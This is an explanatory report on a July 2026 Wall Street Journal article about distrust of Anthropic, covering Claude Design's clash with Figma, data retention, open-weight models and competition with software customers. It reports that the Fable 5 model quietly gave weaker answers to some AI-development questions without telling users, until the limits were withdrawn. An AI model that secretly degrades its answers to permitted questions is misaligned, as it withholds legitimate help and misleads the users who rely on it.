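# The Silicon Valley backlash against Anthropic reported by the Wall Street Journal in July 2026

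## What the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026

Anthropic is an American AI company that makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, co-founded it in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over disagreements about safety. On 28 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal published *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*, which reported that startup founders, software executives and AI researchers were losing trust in Anthropic, and that some were turning to cheaper models from other makers. The Hindustan Times reprinted the article under licence on 29 July.

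The article covers four complaints about Anthropic. First, it sells products that compete with its partners. The main example is Claude Design, a tool for making prototypes and slides, which some people saw as aimed at the design software company Figma. Second, its new model Fable 5 gave weaker answers to some questions about AI development, at first without telling the user. Third, Anthropic keeps the data customers send to that model for 30 days. Fourth, its executives warn about the dangers of AI models that anyone can download, which critics see as an attempt to hold back cheaper rivals. Anthropic's spokesperson told the Journal that the company's measures were necessary to secure its models and stop adversaries from using them to create serious risks.

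Several outlets retold the article at length within days. The fullest retelling, 凤凰网科技's *抢伙伴业务、倡导封闭AI生态，硅谷掀起反Anthropic风潮* (2026), is in Chinese and comes from the technology desk of the portal ifeng. Antipov (2026) retold the article in Russian in *Партнер сегодня — конкурент завтра. Кремниевая долина решила прекратить фокусы Anthropic*, and 卜 retold it for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *“不作死就不会死”，硅谷开始反Anthropic，Claude产品被强令封杀*. The trade site Techstrong.ai published an English version, *Silicon Valley Turns on Anthropic as Safety Rhetoric Clashes With Commercial Ambition*, which has the quotations in their English wording. The four versions closely agree on who spoke and what they complained about, so they are a fair guide to what the Journal printed, though a less certain one to its exact phrasing.

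### How Anthropic sells its models

People and organisations can subscribe to Claude and use it directly, but software companies mostly buy access through an API, the interface through which their software sends requests to a model and receives answers. Anthropic bills this use by the token, a unit of text equal to about three-quarters of an English word. At its launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million tokens received, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At those prices, a 3,000-word request with a 750-word answer uses roughly 4,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, and costs about nine cents. For a product that makes a million such requests a month, the monthly bill is about $90,000.

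An application builder is a company that sells software built on another company's model. When someone asks a builder's note-taking program to summarise a meeting, the program sends the notes and some instructions over the API. The model runs on computers operated by Anthropic or a cloud company, and the program displays the answer it receives. The builder never holds a copy of the model. If the model's maker raises the price, retires a version, adds a restriction or changes how long it stores requests, the change affects the builder's product. Tim Leehealey, co-founder of Strike48, told Techstrong.ai that price increases on older Claude models had cost his firm "30K a day for a period", and that Anthropic had then discontinued the models the firm had standardised on.

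Supply can also stop altogether. In June, US export controls forced Anthropic to take its two strongest models offline for nearly three weeks.

Claude is a closed model, so customers can use it only through its maker's service. The alternative in the Journal's article is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone can then download the model, run it and modify it. A company that builds on one pays for computing but pays no fee to the model's maker, and it can adapt the model to its own task and install its own safeguards. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) described such models as cheaper and more flexible but harder to control after release, and noted that Chinese developers dominated the category. The Journal's article described them as coming close to the American frontier models, the most capable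 ones available at a given time, which made leaving Claude thinkable for a company that needs a strong model.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were Anthropic's frontier models that summer. Anthropic had at first judged Mythos so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient, and had let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later it released a public version, Fable 5, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic described Fable 5 at launch as more capable than any model it had made generally available. Its safeguards detect certain requests, mainly about hacking and sensitive biology, and block, redirect or weaken the model's answers. The limits on AI development questions, which set off the researchers' complaint, were in addition to these safeguards. Mythos 5 went to selected partners without Fable's safety classifiers,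 the programs that screen requests.

### Whom the Journal quoted

The Journal quoted six outsiders by name. One of them, Kevin Bryan, took Anthropic's side.

| Speaker | Role | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Field | Chief executive of Figma | Anthropic had not been "consistently candid" in its communications |
| Sarah Sachs | Head of AI at Notion, a note-taking platform | Some companies may have trusted Anthropic too much |
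| Vishal Misra | Vice dean of computing and AI at Columbia University's engineering school | Anthropic makes great products, but it frightens the public about open models and so gains leverage for rules that favour it |
| Mark Suman | Co-founder and chief executive of Maple, an AI productivity startup | Anthropic objects when others train on its models' outputs, yet it trained on the whole internet without paying royalties |
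| Mahesh Lambe | AI researcher at a San Francisco protest in favour of open-weight models | The frontier laboratories are "hoarding intelligence" |
| Kevin Bryan | Associate professor at the University of Toronto who studies innovation | The fears about releasing frontier models openly are real and widely shared |

Judging by the retellings, Field did not speak to the Journal for the article. The newspaper got his remark from people who attended the event where he made it. Upstarts Media, which had two sources in the room, had already reported a slightly longer version: "They were not consistently candid in their communications." Because both newsrooms relied on people who were present, the wording is fairly reliable, though this doesn't show whether the remark was fair to Anthropic. Sachs was at the same event and spoke about lessons for the industry as a whole.

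Documents support the firmest parts of the article. More than 70 companies had signed an open letter in support of open-weight models. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) also found that Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory that had not signed. Amodei had set out the company's position in a public post on 27 July, writing that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." The existence of the hidden limits in Fable 5 and the 30-day storage of conversations is not in dispute either, though their motives and consequences are. Anthropic apologised for the limits and made them visible to users. Its spokesperson confirmed to the Journal that the storage applied only to Fable and Mythos, and added that employees could not view the stored conversations and that the company had promised not to train new models on them.

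The most commercially significant claim comes from unnamed founders and startup executives. According to 凤凰网科技, they called Claude Design a wake-up call that Anthropic might build tools to compete with them and take their customers. They then turned in earnest to cheaper open-weight models, especially ones from outside the American frontier laboratories. The claim is hard to check without names, but anonymity doesn't make it false, since founders who still buy from Anthropic have an obvious reason to want it. Unnamed companies also worried that stored data would help Anthropic build competing products, and some of the critics who suspected Anthropic of using safety warnings against its competitors were unnamed government officials. The Journal also reported a fear among people in technology and policy generally that Anthropic and OpenAI would end up dividing the market between them.

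The retellings don't make clear how far the switching had gone. Antipov writes that some young companies are starting to look at cheaper models, while 凤凰网科技 reports that founders have begun to move to them. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a Silicon Valley backlash* (2026) goes furthest, reporting that founders, executives and researchers have "moved budgets" to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. These accounts could cover both companies that are testing an alternative and companies that have cancelled their contracts, which would affect Anthropic's income very differently.

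### What the article does not measure

None of the retellings gives a figure for the customers or revenue Anthropic had lost. Anyone retelling the story would have repeated such a figure, so the Journal very probably had none. There is also no survey of founders, no estimate of what share of them had switched, and no named company that told the newspaper it had dropped Claude. The article is good evidence that distrust existed, had reached senior people at well-known software companies, and had several distinct causes, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic was losing business.

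Two of the retellings add material that a reader could easily mistake for the Journal's. 卜 describes a document, taken from a Reddit post, that tells a company's staff to stop using all Anthropic products by 31 August 2026, on the US government's instructions. That company would be a customer lost to a government order, not to a founder's change of heart. Techstrong.ai added comments that executives, including Leehealey, had emailed to it. Some of these cast doubt on an exodus. Tom Siebel, chief executive of the software company C3.ai, credited Anthropic with "unlimited pricing power" and saw only "some possibility" that people would adopt Chinese and open-weight models.

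### Anthropic's position that summer

The complaints were about a company that was doing very well commercially. On 28 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed. Its annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had passed $47 billion earlier that month. Claude was sold through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, the three largest cloud platforms, and Anthropic called it the first frontier model available on all three.

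Four days later Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Companies must register with the commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic had not yet set a price or a number of shares. By late July the Journal expected a sale as early as the autumn. The timing added to the suspicion about motives, because widely available free models could limit what Anthropic charges and therefore what investors would pay for its shares.

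The day after the Journal's article, Axios called Anthropic the most isolated of the leading AI companies, at odds with developers, policymakers and partners. Axios also said Anthropic was arguably in the strongest position of any AI laboratory in the world. Anthropic's models led most independent benchmarks, and business customers kept paying premium prices despite the anger over cost and restrictions.

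That last observation is the closest thing to a contemporary check on the Journal's claim about switching, and it suggests the opposite, though Axios gave no figures. The revenue figure from May is less useful than it looks. Anthropic reached it before releasing Fable 5, so it can't reflect any reaction to the hidden limits or the 30-day storage. It also came only weeks after the launch of Claude Design, and a company that started looking for another model in late April would probably not have finished moving by then.

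### Events from April to July 2026

Most of these dates come from Upstarts Media, Axios and Anthropic's announcements. The date Anthropic withdrew the hidden limits comes from a critical Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *Claude现在是赛博田柯宇* (2026).

- **14 April:** Mike Krieger, co-lead of the Anthropic team that developed Claude Design, resigns from Figma's board.
- **17 April:** Anthropic announces Claude Design.
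- **20 April:** Field makes the "consistently candid" remark at an AI event.
- **28 May:** Anthropic announces its $65 billion funding round.
- **1 June:** Anthropic submits its draft registration for a share sale.
- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- **11 June:** Anthropic withdraws the hidden limits on AI development questions.
- **June:** US export controls force both models offline for nearly three weeks.
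- **25 July:** Supporters of open-weight models protest in central San Francisco.
- **25–26 July:** Google and OpenAI join the signatories of the open letter.
- **27 July:** Amodei publishes his post on open-weight models.
- **28 July:** The Wall Street Journal publishes its article.

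## Figma's complaint about the launch of Claude Design

Figma makes a program for designing the screens of websites and apps. In April 2026 the stock market valued the company at about $10 billion. Figma was a customer of Anthropic, and a senior Anthropic employee sat on its board. When Anthropic launched Claude Design that month, Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, complained about Anthropic's candour.

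### Partners before April

Figma already used Anthropic's models in Figma Make, a tool that turns written instructions into working prototypes. Anthropic's *Figma transforms ideas into interactive software with Claude* presents this as a success story in which Claude Opus 4.6 generates complex interactive apps for designers, developers and product managers who write no code themselves.

The companies had also connected their products in the other direction. According to Anthropic's *Figma* page, Claude users could add a Figma connector, select part of a design and have Claude write matching code that reused their own company's components. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI tools to read from and write to other programs. In February 2026 the companies added Code to Canvas, which turns an interface built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent,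 into an editable design on Figma's canvas.

TechInformed's *Figma connects Codex and Claude Code via MCP* described Figma's parallel arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose coding agents compete directly, as "a multi-vendor control layer, not a partnership". Figma's reasoning was that coding agents would change, but people would still meet on its canvas to arrange, compare and agree on what to build. The plan could survive a change of coding agent, but it was more exposed to a supplier that offered its own place for that work.

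### From the invitation to Field's remark

A few weeks before the launch, Anthropic asked Figma and Canva, another design software company, to become partners in it. Digital Today, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that both companies at first saw the new tool as complementary to their own.

Mike Krieger resigned from Figma's board on Tuesday 14 April, and Figma disclosed the resignation to the Securities and Exchange Commission that day. The same day, The Information reported that Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, would come with design tools that could compete with Figma's main product, according to *Anthropic CPO leaves Figma's board*.

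Figma withdrew from the launch at some point in these weeks. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic competes with the customers buying its AI models* (2026), which summarises a later story in The Information, says Figma did so because it had learned that the tool would rival its own product. The date is not public, so it isn't clear whether Figma withdrew before or after Krieger left.

Anthropic announced Claude Design on Friday 17 April, with Canva, but not Figma, as a partner. The following Monday, Andrew Reed, a member of Figma's board, asked Field about Anthropic on stage at a private AI event, according to *How A Board Departure And Product Launch Sparked An Anthropic And Figma Feud* (Konrad, 2026). Field praised Krieger, saying "Mike is a great guy, and he was awesome on the board." He then said that Anthropic had not been "consistently candid". People in the technology industry would have recognised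 the phrase, because OpenAI's board had used nearly the same words when it dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

In the words that became public, Field did not specify which communications he meant. The detailed allegation about what Anthropic had told its partners appeared only in June, in The Information. It fits Field's remark well, but it is an inference that he was referring to the same communications.

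### Krieger's role at Anthropic

Krieger was no longer Anthropic's chief product officer when he resigned from Figma's board, although some news reports, including *Anthropic CPO leaves Figma's board* and *Anthropic just launched Claude Design*, gave him that title. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Labs* announced that after two years in the role he was joining Labs, the team that develops experimental products, and that Ami Vora would lead the product organisation. *Anthropic shakes up C-suite to expand its internal incubator* (Field, 2026) gave his new title as "member of technical staff". He would lead Labs with Ben Mann and report to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

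The correction makes the conflict of interest more direct, because Krieger was co-leading the team that made Claude Design. A chief product officer oversees everything a company sells and might have had little to do with one experimental tool. From 13 January to 14 April, Krieger co-led the team while sitting on the board of Figma, the company with the most obvious reason to worry about the tool. Directors normally see a company's plans before the public does.

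There is no public evidence that Krieger misused anything he learned at Figma. Simply Wall St's *Krieger Exit Puts Figma Board Oversight And Valuation Discount In Focus* noted that Figma disclosed no disagreement and no reason for the departure. US rules require a listed company to report a director's resignation over a disagreement about how it runs its business, so Figma's silence is some evidence that there was no such disagreement, as is Field's praise. The open questions are when Labs began work on Claude Design, when Krieger told Figma about it, and whether he stayed out of board discussions that touched on AI design tools. The arrangement was ordinary, though awkward, if he told the board in January and stayed out of those discussions, but Field's anger is much easier to understand if Figma found out in April.

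### What Claude Design did, and where it met Figma

Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Design by Anthropic Labs*, describes a tool in which a user writes what they need and Claude builds a first version. The user then refines it by talking to Claude, commenting on a particular element, editing text directly, or moving sliders that change spacing, colour and layout. During set-up, Claude reads a company's code and design files and uses them to build a design system, the shared set of colours, fonts and components that keeps the company's screens consistent. Later projects apply this system automatically.

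Users can export a finished design to Canva or save it as a PDF, a PowerPoint file or a web page. They can also send it to Claude Code, which turns it into working software. Figma was not an export destination at launch. Anthropic labelled the tool a research preview and included it in paid Claude plans, within subscribers' usual limits. For large organisations, it was off until an administrator switched it on.

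Much of this has little to do with Figma's main business. Pitch decks, one-page summaries and social media graphics are closer to what people make in Canva or PowerPoint. A founder who types a paragraph and gets a passable mock-up may never have paid for a Figma seat. At launch, Claude Design also could not replace a canvas where a dozen professionals draw and adjust the same screens by hand, or the tools a large company uses to keep thousands of screens consistent. According to The Next Web's *Figma's numbers say AI is a tailwind* (2026), free AI tools could not easily copy collaborative workflows and design systems built for large companies, and about 78% of the 2,000 companies on the Forbes list were Figma customers.

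Claude Design and Figma's products overlap in prototyping and in the step from design to code. In its list of uses for Claude Design, Anthropic first suggested that designers turn static mock-ups into interactive prototypes to show to test users. It then suggested that product managers sketch the flow of a feature and pass it to Claude Code. Figma was selling tools for both tasks, and its tool for the first, Figma Make, ran partly on Claude. A customer could use Claude Design and Claude Code to get from an idea to a working program without opening Figma.

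Anthropic updated Claude Design in June and has widened its connections to other companies' software. The *Claude Design* product page now lists connectors to Adobe, Canva and others, and Adobe contributed a supportive statement about finishing Claude's drafts in Adobe Express. At its own June conference, Figma announced Code Layers, which turn static designs into interactive prototypes backed by code, along with an AI agent that works on the canvas and new tools for animation, shaders and 3D. Anthropic had already offered prototypes with shaders and 3D in its April post. By the summer, changes by both companies had made the two products much more similar than they were when Claude Design launched.

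### What Anthropic told its partners

The central allegation comes from The Information's June story, *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*. According to its sources, Anthropic first told the partners that the tool would not have precise editing or collaboration between users, but days before the launch the partners learned that it would have both. Those features matter because they let a team finish the work in the tool, rather than use it only to produce rough drafts for Figma.

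Anthropic's launch post shows that the features were there in some form on the first day. It has headings for fine-grained controls and collaboration, and colleagues with edit access could change a design and talk to Claude together in a group conversation. But the account of what Anthropic said about the features some weeks earlier comes from unnamed people, who may well work for companies with a grievance, and no message or presentation from those talks has surfaced.

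Canva's statement in the launch post slightly and indirectly supports the sources' account. It says that drafts from Claude Design, once brought into Canva, "instantly become fully editable and collaborative designs". This matches the division of labour the sources describe, in which Claude makes the draft and the partner's software provides the editing and collaboration. It fits a little oddly with Anthropic's description, in the same post, of a tool that already did some of both. Canva's wording may be left over from the earlier plan, or it may just be how Canva advertises itself.

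Even if the sources are right, there is more than one possible explanation. Anthropic may have hidden the features because it wanted Figma's name on the launch. It may equally have described the product honestly as it stood and then added to it. Labs exists to build quickly and change course, and Anthropic's models write much of the team's code, so a lot could have changed in a few weeks. "Collaboration" and "precise editing" are also loose terms. To someone at Figma, collaboration means many people moving objects on one canvas, and precise editing means placing each object exactly. A shared link, a group chat and a spacing slider fall well short of that, so an Anthropic employee could have said in good faith that the tool lacked Figma's kind of collaboration. This last explanation is weaker than it looks, though, because Figma left when it saw the real feature list. Whatever Anthropic had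 said, Figma had the wrong idea of the product, and only Anthropic could have corrected it early.

Anthropic answered publicly that the tool fills a gap. TechCrunch's *Anthropic launches Claude Design, a new product for creating quick visuals* reported the company's statement that Claude Design was meant to complement Canva, not replace it, and was for people without a design background. TweakTown's *Anthropic launches Claude Design, and it's trying to work with Canva* repeated the point, with some surprise that Anthropic was not presenting the tool as the only one a user would need. Konrad's sources added that Anthropic hadn't expected a quarrel. This is believable, because companies rarely invite a business to help launch a product if they expect that business to feel attacked by it, and Anthropic had promised to make it easier to connect Claude Design to the tools that teams already use.

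The answer only addresses Canva, whose customers are different from Figma's. It is also hard to reconcile with the launch post, which begins by saying that experienced designers have to ration how many ideas they explore and that the new tool gives them room to explore more. One customer quoted in the post, the education company Brilliant, said its most complex pages had taken more than 20 prompts in other tools and took two in Claude Design. *Anthropic just launched Claude Design* found the claim that the tools complement each other hard to take entirely at face value, given Krieger's resignation. The launch post is a better reason for doubt, since it shows that professional designers were among the intended users from the start.

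Canva, which had received the same invitation, stayed and said in the launch announcement that it had "loved collaborating with Anthropic over the past couple of years", though a partner would be unlikely to criticise Anthropic there. Canva's support counts against the idea that Anthropic was out to injure every design company it dealt with, but it is little evidence of whether Figma was misled, because the launch treated the two companies very differently. Anthropic built an export button that sends users to Canva. Canva was adding a way to import and edit web pages made in Claude, according to The Next Web's *Canva becomes the design layer inside Claude with new Anthropic partnership*, and it had 265 million monthly users who could use it. The launch also gave Canva a new source of drafts, a day after it had unveiled its own AI overhaul.

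### What Figma's share price can and can't show

Figma's shares fell about 7% on the launch of Claude Design, a one-day loss of roughly $700 million for a company worth around $10 billion. They fell by about 52% over the first half of 2026. Neither fall was necessarily caused by Anthropic alone, so neither is a reliable measure of the damage it did to Figma.

Nearly nine-tenths of the fall in Figma's share price in the first half of 2026 came before anyone could use Claude Design. When Krieger resigned, Simply Wall St put the price at $20.34, down 45.9% since New Year. That implies a starting price of about $37.60 and, after the half-year's 52% fall, a price of about $18 at the end of June. Investors had been worrying about AI and design software for months. When Google upgraded Stitch, its free AI design tool, in March, Figma's shares lost 8.8% in one day, a bigger drop than the one Anthropic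 caused.

A share price is also a poor measure of how many customers a company has, because it reflects what investors expect the company to earn over many years and how much they will pay for those earnings today. Suppose investors value a software company at ten dollars for every dollar of yearly sales, then grow nervous about AI and will pay only six. If sales rise by 40% in the meantime, the company is still worth 16% less than before, even if it hasn't lost a single customer. The launch of a strong rival can make investors this nervous overnight, based on a forecast that may turn out to be right.

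In August Figma reported its fastest growth in the period and raised its sales forecast, but its shares fell about 16% in after-hours trading. The Next Web's *Figma grew 48% and raised its outlook* attributed the fall to the cost of building and running AI features. Salesforce, ServiceNow, Intuit and Adobe slipped as well. By 4 November Figma's shares were down about 41% for the year, at around $22, which was still higher than before Claude Design existed. The next day, after another set of results that beat forecasts, they traded near $18.70, about a tenth below where they had opened. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Figma Drops 10% After Filing Q3 2026 Results With the SEC* (2026) tied the drop to the results, but the Nasdaq 100 index lost 5.55% in the same session, so a good part of the drop was unrelated to Figma. Jadeja's *FIG Stock Could Surprise Wall Street as Figma Pushes Deeper Into AI* (2026) reported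 that the shares were sliding towards their lowest point in a year at the end of November.

### What Figma's results show

Sales are a better test, and they went up. Fortune (2026) reported results for the fourth quarter of 2025, The Next Web for the first quarter of 2026, and Figma's own results release (2026) for the second. For the third quarter, which ended in September, *Figma (NYSE:FIG) Releases Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.32 EPS* (Williams, 2026) gives the revenue, and *Figma Expands AI Credits at Current Prices as Shares Fall 7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the growth rate. The last column is calculated from the revenue figures.

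| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $303.8 million | 40% | about 11% |
| January–March 2026 | $333.4 million | 46% | 10% |
| April–June 2026 | $370.1 million | 48% | 11% |
| July–September 2026 | $391.4 million | 43% | 6% |

Claude Design was available for almost all of the April–June quarter, and Figma grew faster that quarter than in the previous one. The number of its customers paying more than $100,000 a year rose from 1,525 at the end of March to 1,635 at the end of June. Figma would not have posted these figures if customers had left in large numbers that spring.

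They don't rule out smaller or slower losses. Figma began enforcing limits on AI use on 18 March and selling credits to customers who wanted more, so the second quarter was the first full quarter of credit sales. Rising revenue from credits could hide some cancelled seats. About 5% of the higher-tier users who had gone over the limit were no longer active by 30 April, according to The Next Web. The new charges are a likelier cause than Claude Design, which had been out for less than two weeks by then.

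Figma also publishes a net dollar retention rate, which compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same customers paid a year ago, after subtracting those who left. It was 136% in December, 139% in March and 136% in June. For every $100 these customers were paying in June 2025, they were paying $136 a year later. The rate is strong, and the three-point drop after the launch is too small to support a conclusion. But Figma calculates the rate as if contracts due to expire within twelve months will renew on the same terms, so a large company that decided in May to leave the following January would still count in full in June. The rate also covers only customers who were already paying more than $10,000 a year. This leaves out the customers most likely to switch, the small teams without a professional designer that Anthropic said it had in mind.

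The third quarter gives the most reason for doubt. Revenue rose only 6% from the previous quarter, roughly half the earlier pace. Seasonal patterns don't explain the slowdown, because quarter-on-quarter growth was about 10% in the same period of 2025. New credit income may have given the second quarter a lift that couldn't repeat, or competition from Claude Design, Stitch and similar tools may have slowed growth. The published totals can't separate the two explanations. Figma expects growth of about 33% in the last quarter of the year, but it tends to forecast low. It had expected at most $375 million in the third quarter and took in $391 million.

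Competition shows more clearly in Figma's costs. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, fell from 89% in the second quarter of 2025 to 84% a year later as it spent more on running AI features. In October its chief financial officer, Praveer Melwani, said he did not know whether margins would return to their old level and that he was willing to "take the hit". KSL's *Figma CFO says design platform willing to put margins on the line*, a Reuters report, said Figma expected the spending to help it compete with tools from laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In November Figma gave customers more AI credits at the same price, which Melwani told CNBC might reduce revenue in the short term.

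So Figma was keeping its customers, at least the large ones, but spending more to do so. Some of that extra money was probably going to Anthropic, which supplies some of the models behind Figma's features. Figma has started to reduce its dependence on outside models. In the third quarter its in-house model handled twice its earlier share of the work, and Melwani said the company was open to using it wherever it could match other models while being faster or cheaper.

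## Software companies' complaint that Anthropic competes with its customers

Figma built its own canvas and used Claude for some of the features around it. Other application builders are more exposed to competition from Anthropic because their products rely on a language model for most of what they do. Cursor makes software for programmers, Harvey and Legora for lawyers, and Rogo for bankers. Anthropic now sells products to all three professions.

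The builders argue that Anthropic has too many advantages over them. Anthropic can see from API usage which products are growing and how fast, and its prices make up a large part of the builders' costs. It also decides when they can use its next model, and on what terms. It then sells to the same buyers, paying only for the computing its model uses while the builders pay the API price. Their fees help fund the competition. On this view, a company that finds a valuable new use for Claude is doing market research for Anthropic, and the better the company does, the more reason Anthropic has to enter its market.

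Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (March 2026) made a careful version of this argument. It accepted that a supplier may compete with its customers, but warned that the supplier might "degrade or deny service to its rivals" while keeping full access for itself.

### What Anthropic can see and control

Anthropic bills by the token, so it knows how much each customer uses and how quickly that use is growing. It also tracks demand by industry. TechRound, citing slides from an Anthropic finance event, reported that financial services ranked second among Anthropic's industries by enterprise revenue and that about 40% of its 50 largest enterprise customers were in finance. Anthropic launched ten finance agents at about the same time. Any supplier has sales figures like these, which show which customers and industries spend the most but not how a particular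 customer's product works.

In January 2026, Anthropic cut off engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, who were using Claude through Cursor. According to the newsletter State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026), Anthropic found them because they were accessing Claude that way. If so, Anthropic could identify at least some of the people using Claude inside another company's product.

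Anthropic also controls who gets its best model, as the restricted release of Mythos and the limits in Fable 5 showed. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* quoted Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who had predicted in April that soon "only the model creators" would have the most powerful models. Casado sits on Cursor's board, so he has a stake in the dispute. Developers also told The Information that they feared limits on even the basic features of AI apps, but there is no public example of Anthropic weakening Claude for a legal or financial product.

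Anthropic's commercial terms give it more power than it has used. They forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service" without its approval. Read literally, this covers Cursor and, now that Anthropic sells a legal tool, any legal product built on Claude. Brookings pointed out that Anthropic could invoke the clause at any time, and that US competition law would probably not help the customer, since even a monopolist may often refuse to supply a competitor.

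The best-known cut-offs all involved rival AI laboratories. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf, a coding startup, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic cut off OpenAI later that summer and xAI the following January. Windsurf's case should worry application builders most, because the startup competed with Anthropic for the same programmers and lost most of its access over a purchase that OpenAI never completed. But none of these cases shows that Anthropic dropped an independent builder simply because their products competed.

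### Claude Code against Cursor and GitHub Copilot

When Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, programmers were already using Claude through other companies' products, especially Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. An analysis quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Cursor's Conundrum* named those two as Anthropic's largest customers.

Claude Code overtook Cursor in annualised revenue in late 2025 and reached $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*. It also passed GitHub Copilot. Cursor's annualised revenue still grew quickly, from $1.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $2 billion in February and $3 billion by the end of April. The Decoder reported that more than 3,000 customers were each paying Cursor at least $100,000 a year. In March, Brookings cited estimates that each of the three products had about a quarter of the market. Claude Code took a large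 part of a fast-growing market without driving out either rival.

The builders have a stronger complaint about prices. Cursor and Anthropic each sell a $200 monthly plan to heavy users, and the programmer Simon Willison said in July 2025 that most engineers couldn't justify paying for both. Cursor's internal analysis found that a subscriber to Anthropic's plan could use up to $2,000 of computing a month in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*, which drew on a Forbes report. A person who had seen other analyses put the figure at about $5,000 in 2026.

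The website AI Productivity argued that Cursor would pay Anthropic roughly $5,000 at list prices to serve such a user, while Anthropic's own cost might be nearer $500. The $500 figure is a guess from a weak source, but the distinction between list price and Anthropic's cost is sound and clarifies the builders' complaint. By these estimates, if both companies sold this user a $200 plan, Anthropic would lose about $300 a month and Cursor would lose $4,800.

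Such users are rare. The same site put the average Claude Code subscriber's use at about $180 a month at list prices. On a $200 plan, that would leave Cursor $20 to cover its other costs. Anthropic would keep $182 if its computing costs a tenth of the list price. Economists call this a margin squeeze, in which a supplier charges its rivals so much for an input, compared with its own retail price, that they struggle to make money at that price. Cursor probably gets a discount because of its size, so the real gap is likely smaller. Cursor was also losing money on its own consumer subscriptions, although its business plans were profitable.

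Cursor responded by trying to depend less on Anthropic. At a company meeting, its leaders made it the top priority to "build the best coding model", according to a Forbes passage quoted on Cursor's forum in *The future of Cursor is becoming claude code?*. Cursor's Composer models start from open-weight models made by the Chinese company Moonshot, and Amplifying described them as part of an effort to rely less on the frontier laboratories and control its own prices. Musk's company SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Advisor Perspectives, *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition*, 2026). The Decoder thought that growing competition from Cursor's model suppliers had probably made a rich owner more attractive. Cursor's shareholders did extremely well, but the company lost its independence, probably in part because it was competing with its own supplier.

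Anthropic then had an unusually good excuse to stop supplying Cursor, because Cursor's new owner sells a rival model. Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models. Within hours, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said his company would add computing capacity for Claude inside Cursor. This is the best evidence against the idea that Anthropic wants to shut out competing applications. State of AI suggested two commercial reasons for the decision. Claude was the most heavily used family of models in Cursor, and Anthropic had been buying computing from SpaceX since May, so Cursor had protections that a small builder lacks.

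### The legal and finance tools

In February 2026 Anthropic released plugins for legal and financial work in Claude Cowork, its assistant for office tasks. Shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell information and software to lawyers, fell sharply. Brookings considered the drop an overreaction, because most law and finance firms would still want an outside company to monitor and check the software they use for important work.

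Anthropic went further in May with Claude for Legal and the ten finance agents. The agents draft pitch decks, review financial statements, write credit memos, check new clients' identities and refer compliance problems to staff. TechRound noted that financial startups had spent three years building products for these tasks.

Harvey, Legora and Rogo are private companies, so there are no quarterly accounts like Figma's to show how competition from Anthropic has affected them. The best available figure comes from Harvey's co-founder, who said that the number of tokens processed on its platform had risen 14-fold in six months, according to the news site Semafor. Customer numbers need not have risen as much, because AI agents working through a long task use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. Still, the increase suggests that lawyers are not abandoning Harvey for Claude.

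Legora's chief executive, Max Junestrand, dismissed Anthropic's legal tool as weak, and Rogo said that its product served a different need. Both companies have to reassure their customers and investors, so their replies are limited evidence that Anthropic does not threaten them. Legora has not broken with Anthropic. Junestrand appears in Anthropic's *The Problem Solvers*, a page about its customers, next to Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, who praises "how committed the company is to principles". A supplier's marketing page is unlikely to include complaints, but this one shows that two of the companies most often named as victims were willing to endorse Anthropic in public.

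PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026), which summarises The Information's June report, describes other builders' more detailed defences. Some claimed to understand their industries better. Others pointed to industry requirements such as observability, the ability to follow what an AI system did and why. Some also offered customers a choice of models from several makers. Anthropic would find that choice the hardest advantage to copy, since it has little reason to sell its competitors' models. A law firm that wants to switch whenever another model improves has a reason to keep paying a company like Harvey.

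### Claude Tag inside Slack

Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customers, owns the workplace messaging program Slack. It offers an AI assistant in Slack called Slackbot and a separate platform for AI agents called Agentforce. On 23 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Tag in Slack for business customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) explains that an administrator gives Claude access to chosen channels, tools and data, and anyone in a channel can then assign it a task by typing @Claude. Claude remembers relevant information from those channels. Fortune (2026) reported that it also has an optional "ambient" mode, in which it follows up on forgotten threads without a prompt.

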